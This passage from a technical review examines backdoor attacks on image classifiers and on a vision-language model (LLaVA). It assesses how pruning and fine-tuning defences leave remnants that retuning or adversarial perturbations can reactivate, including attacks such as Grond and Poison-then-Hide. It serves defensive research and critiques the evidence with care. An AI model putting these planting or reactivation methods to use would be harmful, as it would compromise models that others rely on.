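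Rankings that use the trigger can also miss backdoor neurons. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) considers a defence that prunes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered inputs. An attacker can train the network to keep this difference small in the backdoor neurons, so the defence ranks other neurons ahead of them. A small change in activation can still have a large effect if the later weights are large.

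**Shared channels.** The pruning-aware attack is the best-documented case, because Liu and colleagues recorded which neurons each kind of input activated and found that clean accuracy fell before or along with ASR during pruning. Abad and colleagues trained a backdoor into a clean spiking network while keeping the last convolutional layer fixed. That layer's filters therefore contained nothing specific to the backdoor, and the trigger's signal could only pass through features that the network had learned from clean recordings. Fine-Pruning on that layer, including the fine-tuning, did not lower ASR, which rose from 79% to 89% on a gesture dataset and stayed at 100% on an event-camera version of CIFAR-10. This also confirms that every weight trained for a backdoor can lie outside the layer that the defender prunes.

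A backdoor spread across many channels can survive the pruning of some of them. In a version of the previous section's toy network without the gate, each of the ten detectors adds 1.5 points directly to "plane". Together they add 15, which is enough to overcome the frog's lead of 10. Pruning any three leaves 10.5, so the backdoor still works, and the defender has to find and prune at least four to stop it.

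Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor of this kind for convolutional classifiers in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They first tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences and found that even attacks with invisible triggers leave prominent backdoor neurons. Their attack, Grond, weakens such neurons throughout training, so the backdoor comes to depend on neurons across the whole network. They report that Grond outperformed all 12 attacks against four pruning defences, including ANP and CLP.

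Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, trained BadNets backdoors to tolerate small changes in the weights. These backdoors generally resisted the pruning of last-layer filters better than ordinary BadNets backdoors did on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. This could be because they were spread across many channels, or only because their channels had become more active on clean images.

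Of the three reasons, only a wide spread is direct evidence against the bottleneck reading, because a network like the toy without a gate has no narrow point to cut. Grond is therefore good evidence that a backdoor does not need a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors, since Xu and colleagues had to train the backdoor to spread out, and the attacks they started from did leave prominent neurons. Missed channels are compatible with a bottleneck, and the backdoor that Shen and colleagues built had one by design. Sharing channels with the clean task is also compatible with a bottleneck, because the clean task can need the backdoor's channels however few there are. In the traffic-sign network, the pruning-aware backdoor survived while confined to about 3% of the last convolutional layer.

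## Retraining a purified model on a few poisoned images

A backdoor that pruning has stopped may still be easy to restart. A researcher who knows the trigger can test this by briefly retraining the purified model on a few poisoned images and measuring how far ASR rises. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test, which they call the Retuning Attack, on models purified by pruning and by fine-tuning. They cite two precedents, one on machine unlearning and one on fine-tuning that undoes a language model's safety training. They acknowledge that the attack is impractical because the attacker would have to change the purified model's weights. It is more useful for measuring how much of the backdoor remains after purification.

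### The retuning test on CIFAR-10

Min and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images (about 2,500) poisoned using the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks. They then purified the networks with five defences. Only ANP prunes; the other four fine-tune the weights and keep every channel. I-BAU searches for changes to the images that mislead the network and trains it to resist them. FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. FST shifts the network's internal features during fine-tuning. BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the network on correctly labelled images that carry it.

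The set-up for ANP, if anything, favours pruning. They tried mask thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and kept the best result, judged by both ASR and clean accuracy. A real defender could not choose this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Wu and Wang pruned channels with a mask value below 0.2, so the higher thresholds should prune more channels.

The researchers retrained each purified network for five epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01, on 1,000 images from the training set. These included 5 poisoned images for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for LC, each with both the trigger and the target label. The rest were clean. A network with the BadNets backdoor was therefore trained on five checkerboard images five times each, and a network with the Blended backdoor on one poisoned image five times. The table gives ASR before and after retraining, in per cent, averaged over three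 random seeds.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned with ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
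| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |

The pruned networks still classified about 94% of clean images correctly after retuning, so their high ASRs do not come from labelling every image "plane". Pruning did no worse than fine-tuning. Averaged over the four attacks, the ANP networks ended with an ASR of 84%, the lowest of the five practical defences, and the I-BAU networks with 98%. The cause of the backdoor's return is therefore not specific to pruning.

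### Why the clean-model control matters

To test whether any network could learn a checkerboard backdoor from five images, Min and colleagues gave the same retraining to a clean network, one that had never had a backdoor. Its ASR on BadNets ended at 0.20%, while the pruned network's rose to 100%. The pruned network must therefore have started with something that the clean network lacked. The relearning advantage is the gap between their final ASRs. For ANP, it is 99.8 points on BadNets, 46.8 on Blended, 81.5 on SSBA and 96.6 on LC.

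This comparison only works with a small number of poisoned images, because a clean network can also learn the backdoor if it sees enough examples. Min and colleagues report that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise the clean network's ASR, although they give no figure. With a few hundred, both networks would probably end near 100%, making the comparison useless. The right number depends on the trigger. Ten SSBA images left the clean network's ASR at 1.26%, perhaps because a trigger that differs from image to image is harder to learn than a fixed patch.

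The clean network's results also give a rough idea of the noise. In a separate set of experiments, it started from the same ASRs but ended at 1.50% on BadNets and 2.77% on Blended, compared with 0.20% and 8.12% in the table. Differences of a few points are therefore not worth interpreting, but the advantages for ANP are much larger. The Blended result is the least certain. Min and colleagues report averages without their spread, so the 54.93% average could include a run in which the backdoor hardly returned.

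The fine-tuning defences prune nothing, yet their networks relearned the backdoor at least as readily on average as the pruned ones. It is therefore unlikely that the main explanation is pruning making a network quicker to learn anything new. The clean network was never pruned, so pruning it with ANP before retuning would settle the question.

A more serious limitation is that retuning may have reopened the pruned channels. ANP leaves their filters in place, and Min and colleagues do not mention a mask that would keep the channels closed. The test is strong evidence that part of the backdoor remained somewhere in the weights, but much weaker evidence that it remained outside the pruned channels.

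### Exact purification as a second control

Past training on poisoned data does not by itself make a network quick to relearn a backdoor. Min and colleagues tested this with exact purification. They added the real trigger to 10% of the images in the defender's clean tuning set, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored networks on this set for 20 epochs. The retuning test then raised ASR to at most 4.93%, about the same as for the clean network. A defender could not normally use exact purification, because it requires the trigger.

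Exact purification may have erased the backdoor completely, or it may have only made the network resistant to retuning. It trained the network for 20 epochs to ignore the trigger, and the poisoned images in the retuning set have to overcome that training before they can rebuild the backdoor. A network could therefore resist retuning even if its old checkerboard detectors still worked. On Blended and LC, the exactly purified networks ended with slightly lower ASR than the clean one, which fits resistance, but the gaps are small enough to be noise. To separate the explanations, one could train a clean network on correctly labelled triggered images before retuning it. If its ASR ended well below that of an ordinary clean network, resistance would be part of the explanation.

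BTI-DBF works almost the same way as exact purification, but it has to train on a reconstructed trigger, which only approximates the real one. Before retuning, every ASR was below 4% with both methods. After retuning, three of the four BTI-DBF backdoors were back above 99%, and the fourth was at 68.57%.

Some pruning methods already include a step close to exact purification. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) describes a defence for someone who has a small set of clean and triggered images. After pruning convolutional layers, the defender fine-tunes the model on all of these images, giving each triggered image its correct label, until the loss on a separate validation set stops improving. The stated aims are to recover clean accuracy and to remove elements of the backdoor from layers that the method does not prune, especially fully connected ones. The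 second aim implies that pruning alone could leave part of a backdoor behind.

### Cases where little of the backdoor returned

How much of a backdoor returns depends on the network as well as on the defence and the attack. Min and colleagues write that all the purification methods quickly recover a high ASR, but this describes averages over attacks, and some individual results are much lower. After I-BAU, the ASR on ResNet-50 reached only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for LC, although both had returned to 99% or more on ResNet-18, a shallower network. After FT-SAM, LC reached 17.96% on ResNet-50 and 12.23% on DenseNet-161, another convolutional architecture. After BTI-DBF, Blended reached 26.20% on DenseNet-161. These results are still above those of the clean networks, which ended between 1.27% and 4.64% on the two architectures, so the purified networks had some relearning advantage in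 every case.

ANP had no comparable successes on the larger networks. On ResNet-50, all four backdoors returned to between 76.51% and 92.02%. On DenseNet-161, ANP failed to remove the BadNets backdoor, and the other three returned to 93.72% (Blended), 47.47% (SSBA) and 71.10% (LC).

The one clear exception for pruning came when Min and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images in the original training set. These are the ASRs of ANP-pruned ResNet-18 networks after retuning:

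| Original poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.11% | 0.82% | 48.21% |
| 5% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% |
| 10% | 100% | 76.96% | 91.92% |

For each attack, the backdoor returned at least as strongly when the original training had been more heavily poisoned. This is further evidence that retuning built on something learned earlier, because it used the same small number of poisoned images in each case.

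With 1% poisoning, attack success on the pruned Blended network rose only from 0.29% to 0.82%, which is lower than the clean network's 2.77%. The retuning was strong enough to revive a Blended backdoor at this poisoning rate, since it raised attack success on networks purified with I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF from below 4% to between 95.21% and 99.91%. Pruning with ANP seems to have removed or permanently disabled everything the retuning could build on, as the whole-computation reading predicts.

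It is one result out of 18 for ANP, and the other 17 all ended above 47%. The exception still matters, because nobody knows which of the pruned channels could reopen. Perhaps they happened to stay shut in this network but reopened in the others. In that case the backdoor's return in the other 17 would be weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it appears, and the exception would be the most informative case. Repeating the test with the pruned channels fixed at zero would show whether this is so.

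The evidence on pruning is also limited to one dataset. Min and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 10 to 35 poisoned images, but only for FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. ASR returned to between 38% and 100% in those tests, but stayed below 3% in the clean networks.

### A second group's results

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a replication by a different group, applied the retuning test to networks purified with ANP (a pruning method), BTI-DBF and SAU (a defence based on adversarial training). All three defences had achieved low ASRs against a range of attacks. After retuning, ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean control models remained resistant under the same settings.

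Both groups also proposed a new defence that performs well on the test, which gave them a reason to choose settings where older defences look bad. The clean-model control limits how much this could distort the comparison, because using more poisoned images or training for longer would make the older defences look worse but would also raise the clean model's ASR.

### Re-poisoning a pruned vision-language model

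Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, ran a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that writes answers to questions about images. In LLaVA, a small adapter of two fully connected layers converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning only this adapter on 3,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model writes "you have been hacked lol". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 512 triggered test images for which the output contains this phrase.

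The experiments covered two attacks on image captioning. Their version of BadNets puts a 30×30 patch of random noise in the upper left of the image and replaces the whole caption with a target phrase. TrojVLM also uses a patch, but it inserts the phrase at a random position in an otherwise normal caption.

Yang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning, CLP and their own method, OrthoPurify, which removes selected directions from the weight changes made during fine-tuning. They had to adapt the pruning methods, because the adapter has no convolutional channels. For Fine-Pruning, they removed the least active neurons, as many as possible without lowering caption quality by more than 2.5%, and then fine-tuned the adapter on 1,000 clean examples. CLP removed neurons with unusually large weights. The ASRs at this stage were:

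| Defence | BadNets | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.59% | 3.71% |
| CLP | 59.77% | 50.59% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. The models defended with Fine-Pruning and CLP reached a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR of the OrthoPurify models rose much more slowly. They conclude that pruning suppresses the backdoor's behaviour but leaves its underlying structure in the weights.

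The CLP result does not really support this conclusion. The trigger still worked on the CLP models more than half the time before any re-poisoning, so CLP had not removed most of the backdoor. Only the Fine-Pruning models lost their backdoors and then regained them.

The Fine-Pruning result is hard to interpret because the experiment has no clean-model control. The 50 samples are a sixth of the 300 that originally planted the backdoor, a far larger share than in the CIFAR-10 test, which used five images compared with the original 2,500. A LLaVA adapter that never had the backdoor might therefore also learn it from 50 samples. OrthoPurify is a partial substitute for the missing control, because its slower rise shows that 50 samples do not affect every adapter equally. But a clean adapter might learn the backdoor as fast as the one treated with Fine-Pruning, in which case the experiment would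 show that OrthoPurify makes the backdoor harder to learn but would provide no evidence about what pruning leaves behind. The LLaVA result is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result, but it is much weaker evidence for a relearning advantage.

### Retraining on clean images alone

In every experiment described so far in this section, the retraining data paired the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. The results therefore show how easily someone who has the trigger can restore a backdoor, but they don't show that a pruned backdoor returns by itself. It is much less clear what happens when someone downloads a purified model and fine-tunes it on ordinary photographs without the trigger.

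Researchers usually expect clean fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that a network may eventually lose the backdoor as its weights change, because nothing in the clean data maintains it. Liu and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since clean fine-tuning after pruning further lowered the attack success rate in their speech network and did not revive the backdoor in their face network.

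In a more recent example, Yang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to LLaVA, pruning the model and then training it for two epochs on clean examples. The attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets ended at 0.59%, but it stayed at 98.44% when the unpruned model received the same clean fine-tuning. Pruning must have made the difference, and the clean training that followed did not undo it. The results for TrojVLM were similar, with an ASR of 3.71% after pruning and 96.09% without it. Against the Blended attack, however, Fine-Pruning ended with an ASR of 86.91%. Either pruning missed the backdoor or clean training revived it, and the final ASR alone is not enough to tell which.

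The main evidence on the other side has the same problem. Lin and colleagues report that clean fine-tuning can revive a backdoor, but their comparison gives only final figures.

A direct test would repeat the retuning experiment without the poisoned images, but Min and colleagues did not include this condition. It would be especially useful for the Blended attack, where the retuning set had one poisoned image and 999 clean ones. Without this comparison, one cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.30% to 54.93% came from the poisoned image and how much from further training on the clean ones.

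Some attackers design backdoors to appear only after clean fine-tuning, and results on these are weak evidence about ordinary backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents one for pretrained image encoders. The attacker simulates several fine-tuned copies of the encoder and optimises a trigger that works on them. She then trains the encoder on the backdoor and the victim's expected task, and suppresses the backdoor before releasing the model.

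Jin and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning on a ResNet-50 that the victim adapts to classify aerial photographs. When the defender pruned the released model first, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.16%, but the victim's fine-tuning on clean data raised it to 60.46%, compared with 87.05% without pruning. When the defender pruned after the victim's fine-tuning, ASR fell to 20.13% and clean accuracy fell from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 92.38% but raised ASR to 47.63%.

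Here a pruned backdoor grew stronger during training on clean data alone. But part of the second rise may reflect the network's general recovery, since a network that misclassifies more than a third of clean images may also respond less reliably to a trigger. The attack also depended on its specially optimised trigger. When Jin and colleagues used Gaussian noise or a sinusoidal pattern instead, the backdoor worked after poisoning, but clean fine-tuning largely erased it, even without pruning.

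## Setting off the backdoor again with an altered input

Changing only the image cannot restore the channels that the defender pruned, though retuning the network may. If an altered checkerboard still makes the pruned network output "plane", the signal must have passed through parts of the network that the defender did not prune.

If an altered trigger fools a purified network, part of the backdoor may have survived, or the network may simply be as easy to fool as any other. Even in an ordinary network, an attacker can usually compute a small change to a photograph of a frog that makes the network classify it as a plane. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. To find the change, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, much as training follows the gradient with respect to the weights.

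A hypothetical case shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a clean network scores "frog" 10 points above "plane" on an image of a frog. A purified network does the same, except that a remnant of its backdoor adds 4 points to "plane" when the checkerboard is present. The outcome then depends on how many points the attacker's perturbation (the computed change to the image) can add:

| Size of perturbation | Points added to "plane" | Clean network | Purified network with a remnant |
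|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | "frog", by 5 | "frog", by 1 |
| Medium | 7 | "frog", by 3 | "plane", by 1 |
| Large | 11 | "plane", by 1 | "plane", by 5 |

Only the medium perturbation shows that part of the backdoor remains. The large one gives an ASR of 100% on both the purified and the clean network, so its success on the purified network is not evidence that anything survived. An informative experiment therefore needs the same search on a clean network, with a perturbation small enough that the attack mostly fails there.

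### One perturbation for every triggered image

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for a single perturbation $\Delta$ that they could add to every triggered image. With $\delta(x)$ for the triggered image and $p$ for the target class, they solved

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\ \sum_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(\delta(x)+\Delta),\,p\big)-\lambda\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq p}q_k\big)\Big]$$

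where $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for the perturbed image, and $\rho$ limits the size of the perturbation. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class, and the second penalises a high probability for any other class. Neither term refers to the backdoor. On a clean network, the same formula describes an ordinary adversarial attack on images that happen to have a checkerboard in the corner.

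The main experiments applied six defences to seven backdoors planted in a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. NC reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, and NAD fine-tunes the network to match the attention maps of a teacher network. The others were I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST. None of the six defences in the first version of the paper prunes channels.

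The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. Zhu and colleagues computed it from 1,000 triggered images and measured ASR on separate test images. With full access to the network they used its gradients. In a harder version they could only submit images and read the class scores, so they used a random search with up to 10,000 queries per image. These are the ASRs in per cent, averaged over the seven attacks:

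| Network | Original trigger | Perturbed trigger, full access | Perturbed trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The perturbation raised the attack success rate by an average of 76.94 percentage points across the defences when the attacker had full access to the model, and by 42.95 points when the attacker could only query it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors had been dormant and that the defences had not eliminated them.

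These rises are much less impressive when compared with the clean network's results. With full access, the purified networks' ASR averaged 93.92%, only 8.92 points above the clean network's. With queries only, the gap was 2.95 points, and the networks treated with NAD, SAU and FST had lower ASRs than the clean one. The clean network's ASR may even have risen more than theirs. If it started near 1%, as it did for the clean CIFAR-10 networks in Min and colleagues' tests, full access raised it by about 84 points.

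The averages for the purified networks also include backdoors that the defence failed to remove. In 8 of the 42 combinations of attack and defence, the original trigger still worked on more than a quarter of images, and NC left four backdoors untouched. Without those eight combinations, the purified networks average about 92.5% with full access and 57.0% with queries only. The excess over the clean network shrinks to 7.5 points with full access and disappears with queries only. This recalculation is rough because the clean network's figures cover all seven triggers and the failures involved only four.

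Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets and on VGG-19, another convolutional network:

| Network and dataset | Full access: clean → purified | Excess | Queries only: clean → purified | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 → 93.92 | 8.92 | 56.98 → 59.93 | 2.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 → 71.04 | 31.28 | 14.02 → 40.81 | 26.79 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 → 67.14 | 13.81 | 50.87 → 61.81 | 10.94 |
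| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 → 85.15 | 16.35 | 43.60 → 51.04 | 7.44 |
| Average | 61.72 → 79.31 | 17.59 | 41.37 → 53.40 | 12.03 |

The excess is largest on Tiny ImageNet, where the clean network resisted best. This would be expected if the purified networks contain a remnant of the backdoor and the perturbation in the CIFAR-10 test is too large to show it clearly. In a separate test on the purified networks, ASR approached 100% against every defence once the perturbation was large enough, and it would presumably do the same on a clean network. A more useful experiment would shrink the perturbation until the clean CIFAR-10 network mostly resisted.

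Even the 31 points on Tiny ImageNet may not all come from the backdoor. The average may again include failed defences, and purification itself could make a network easier to fool. FST, for instance, reinitialises the final layer and retrains it on a small set of images. Putting the clean network through the same defences before attacking it would remove this second explanation.

The excess is also much smaller than in the retuning test, where ASR on the ANP-pruned networks ended 47 to 100 points above the clean network's. The two tests measure different things, since a remnant of the backdoor could help a network relearn it without making the network much easier to fool. But the retuning result is far easier to interpret because the clean network barely responds in that test.

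Two of the paper's other results seem to favour a surviving backdoor, but general adversarial vulnerability could also explain them. In one, Zhu and colleagues computed a perturbation on networks treated with three of the defences and applied it to networks treated with the other three. Average ASR was between 70% and almost 100%. The networks could share a remnant of the backdoor, or they could share adversarial vulnerabilities because they presumably started from the same backdoored weights. (The seven transfer results for FT-SAM are identical to the seven full-access results for I-BAU, so at least one set is probably a copying error.) In the other, for most attacks, ASR with full access rises with the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how closely a purified network's activations resemble those of the backdoored one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU have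 low coefficients because their objectives resemble adversarial training, but such training would also make a network harder to fool.

Results on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, are harder still to interpret, because the main results include no clean CLIP model for comparison and the original triggers still worked fairly often without the perturbation. The researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs so that the model would match triggered images with "banana". After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, average ASR over four attacks was 56.84%, and the perturbation raised it to 92.08%. After CleanCLIP, a stronger fine-tuning defence, the perturbation raised the average from 26.84% to 80.46%.

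In all of these experiments, adding the same perturbation to images without the trigger would help show whether the attack depends on the trigger. If ASR stayed high, the trigger would be irrelevant and the perturbation would be an ordinary adversarial one. If ASR collapsed on the purified network, the network would still be using some signal from the trigger. The main results do not include this check.

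### Turning retraining into a change of the image

In their Query-based Reactivation Attack, Min and colleagues first retuned a copy of the purified network until its backdoor returned. They then trained a small generator network to alter each image so that the purified network, with its weights unchanged, would give the same output for the altered image as the retuned copy gives for the original.

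The retuned copy outputs "plane" for a frog with the checkerboard and "frog" for one without it, and the generator learns to alter each image so that the purified network gives the same output. The generator has three fully connected layers and can change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Min and colleagues trained it on 500 clean and 500 triggered images.

They report that this also worked on clean networks, although they don't give a figure. They suspect that the generator had found something close to ordinary adversarial perturbations. To discourage this, they added a penalty:

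$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{ret}}(x),\,f_{\mathrm{pur}}(x')\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f_{\mathrm{exact}}(x'),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad x'=x+\epsilon\,\phi_\theta(x)$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ is the generator, $\epsilon$ limits the size of its changes, and KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The retuned copy is $f_{\mathrm{ret}}$, and the purified network is $f_{\mathrm{pur}}$. The second term penalises the generator whenever a changed image makes $f_{\mathrm{exact}}$ predict a class other than the correct one, $y$. The network $f_{\mathrm{exact}}$ has gone through exact purification and is used as a stand-in for a clean network.

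With the penalty, the attack raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 66.13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 networks treated with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. ASR stayed low on clean networks. Min and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the generator had found the input changes needed to reactivate the backdoor, rather than typical adversarial perturbations.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the generator is trained to fool the purified network while leaving a clean-like network unaffected. The researchers also chose the penalty weight $\alpha$ partly to reduce success on clean models. A perturbation selected this way should often fail on a genuinely clean network, whether or not the purified network contains any of the old backdoor.

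In the experiment, the generator found changes that fooled the purified networks but not the clean ones. To learn whether this difference is related to the backdoor, one would need to test how easily the same method finds changes that fool only one of two clean networks trained from different random starting weights. Adversarial perturbations made for one network often fail on another, so the generator might succeed there too, in which case fooling only the purified networks would not by itself be evidence of a backdoor.

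The paper's results on clean images need the same caution. When the researchers ran clean images through the generator, the purified network rarely classified the results as the target class, which suggests that the attack depends on the trigger. But the generator's training set included clean images, and its objective included correct outputs on them. Because the generator receives the whole image as input, it could learn to make a strong adversarial change when the checkerboard is present and a harmless one when it is absent. One could test this by adding the change that the generator makes for a triggered frog to the same frog without the checkerboard.

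The attack also depends on retuning having restored the backdoor. Where retuning produced a low ASR, Min and colleagues left the defence out of some additional experiments because the retuned copy had no backdoor behaviour for the generator to imitate. The ANP-pruned network with 1% Blended poisoning would be such a case. The 66-point rise therefore does not independently confirm the retuning results. It does show that changing the image can imitate much of what retuning does, but the figures for clean networks and the unpenalised objective are missing, so it is unclear how much of the rise exceeds ordinary adversarial vulnerability.

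Perturbations made for one defence had an average ASR of 32.1% on networks treated with other defences. This is lower than one might expect if all the purified networks contained the same remnant of the backdoor and the generator had found it. Each defence could damage the backdoor in a different place, and the objective did not require perturbations to work on several networks.

### Searching without the original trigger

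In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) dropped the original trigger from the attacked image. They argue that poisoned training creates a region in the network's feature space that many patterns can reach. They call any pattern other than the original trigger that reaches this region an alternative trigger.

To find such patterns, they first estimated the direction in which the original trigger moves an image's features. They recorded the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, averaged them over clean images and over triggered images, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1. Then they started from a clean image and changed its pixels step by step to maximise

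$$J(x')=-\ell\big(f(x'),\,p\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x'),\,d\rangle$$

where $\varphi(x')$ is the feature vector of the changed image, $d$ is the estimated direction, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours it. The first term is the usual objective of a targeted adversarial attack. The second rewards moving the features the way the original trigger does. The search runs separately for each image, so an alternative trigger here is a different perturbation every time.

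They tested three defences. BAN fine-tunes the network while perturbing its neurons, and reduced the original trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 8.58% and 21.13%. The new search still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, the original triggers worked on 8% to 10% of images and the new search on 63% to 85%. (In this paper an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger has no effect, probably because the count includes images that already belong to the target class.)

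Abad and colleagues report that their alternative triggers often remained highly effective after the third defence, exact purification. This seems to conflict with the results of Min and colleagues, whose exactly purified networks resisted retuning about as well as clean ones. The settings differ (5 epochs of fine-tuning compared with 20), so exact purification may have removed more in one study than in the other. Another possible explanation is that the alternative triggers would work just as well on a network with no backdoor.

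Their introduction reports an ASR above 90% for alternative triggers after defences have neutralised the original. All the results for BAN and NAD are lower. Their tables do contain values above 90% for a fourth treatment, in which they fine-tuned the backdoored network on alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the kind of perturbation used in this fine-tuning still succeeded 97.70% of the time afterwards, and a new search succeeded 97.24% of the time. The treatment therefore failed to stop the perturbations it targeted, so these values are not evidence that a backdoor survived an effective defence.

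Abad and colleagues do not report running the new search on a clean network, so their results do not show how often it would succeed on such a network. They did train clean networks and found that the original triggers had no effect on them, which confirms that those networks had no backdoor.

A high success rate is likely. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a single perturbation of at most 13 brightness levels per pixel fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network on 85% of triggered images. Abad and colleagues could choose a separate perturbation for each image, which makes the task easier. They list 8 brightness levels as their default limit but used 32 for their main results, and they do not state which limit they used in the tests after BAN and NAD. With a limit of 32, the attack might well fool a clean network nearly every time.

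They also ran an ordinary targeted attack on the backdoored networks, without the term for the backdoor direction. The table compares the two searches on ResNet-18, both with a limit of 32 brightness levels. WaNet is an attack whose trigger slightly warps the image, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. Each cell gives the success rate of the ordinary attack and then of the guided one, in per cent:

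| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.89 / 99.78 | 99.67 / 99.53 | 100 / 100 | 93.63 / 92.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.37 / 96.32 | 95.48 / 94.19 | 99.17 / 98.66 | 82.09 / 79.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.20 / 89.48 | 98.08 / 97.52 | 96.36 / 96.30 | 68.80 / 63.44 |

The ordinary attack did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 cases. Abad and colleagues interpret its success as a sign that alternative triggers are common and that different searches reach the same backdoor region. They value the guided search mainly for verifying that a perturbation uses the backdoor. But if an attack that ignores the backdoor succeeds just as often, the success rate is not evidence that a backdoor is involved.

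**What counts as the backdoor region.** The case for alternative triggers then rests on how Abad and colleagues define the region, and their definition is very broad. At first they describe it as lying somewhere within the set of feature vectors that the network classifies as the target class. Later they define it as that entire set:

- A photograph of a real plane, correctly classified, has features in the backdoor region.
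- A clean network has a backdoor region too, because it classifies some feature vectors as "plane".
- Every successful targeted adversarial example is an alternative trigger.

Under this definition, their claim that alternative triggers inevitably exist is close to the well-known fact that targeted adversarial examples exist. It would be a claim about backdoors only if the region excluded the features of real planes and anything else a clean network classifies as "plane".

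The backdoor direction is meant to supply this missing part. In one experiment, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the target class, "plane", rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Other directions may also work. Moving from the average features of other images towards those of real planes would presumably have a similar effect.

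It is also unsurprising that successful perturbations align with the backdoor direction. The final layer scores each class by multiplying the features by a set of weights, and Abad and colleagues found that this direction strongly raises the target class's score. Any perturbation that raises that score is therefore likely to align with the direction somewhat. The guided search found perturbations that aligned more than those from the ordinary search, but its objective rewards alignment. A better comparison would measure, before and after purification, whether perturbations align more with the backdoor direction than with the direction towards real planes.

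One of Abad and colleagues' own findings suggests that the backdoor does not attract adversarial perturbations in general. When they searched for any misclassification, with no target class, the attacker's class was among the least common results. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of images were assigned to it. They infer that the backdoor region is far from most images. If so, an adversarial search aimed at "plane" may well reach that class through ordinary plane features rather than the backdoor.

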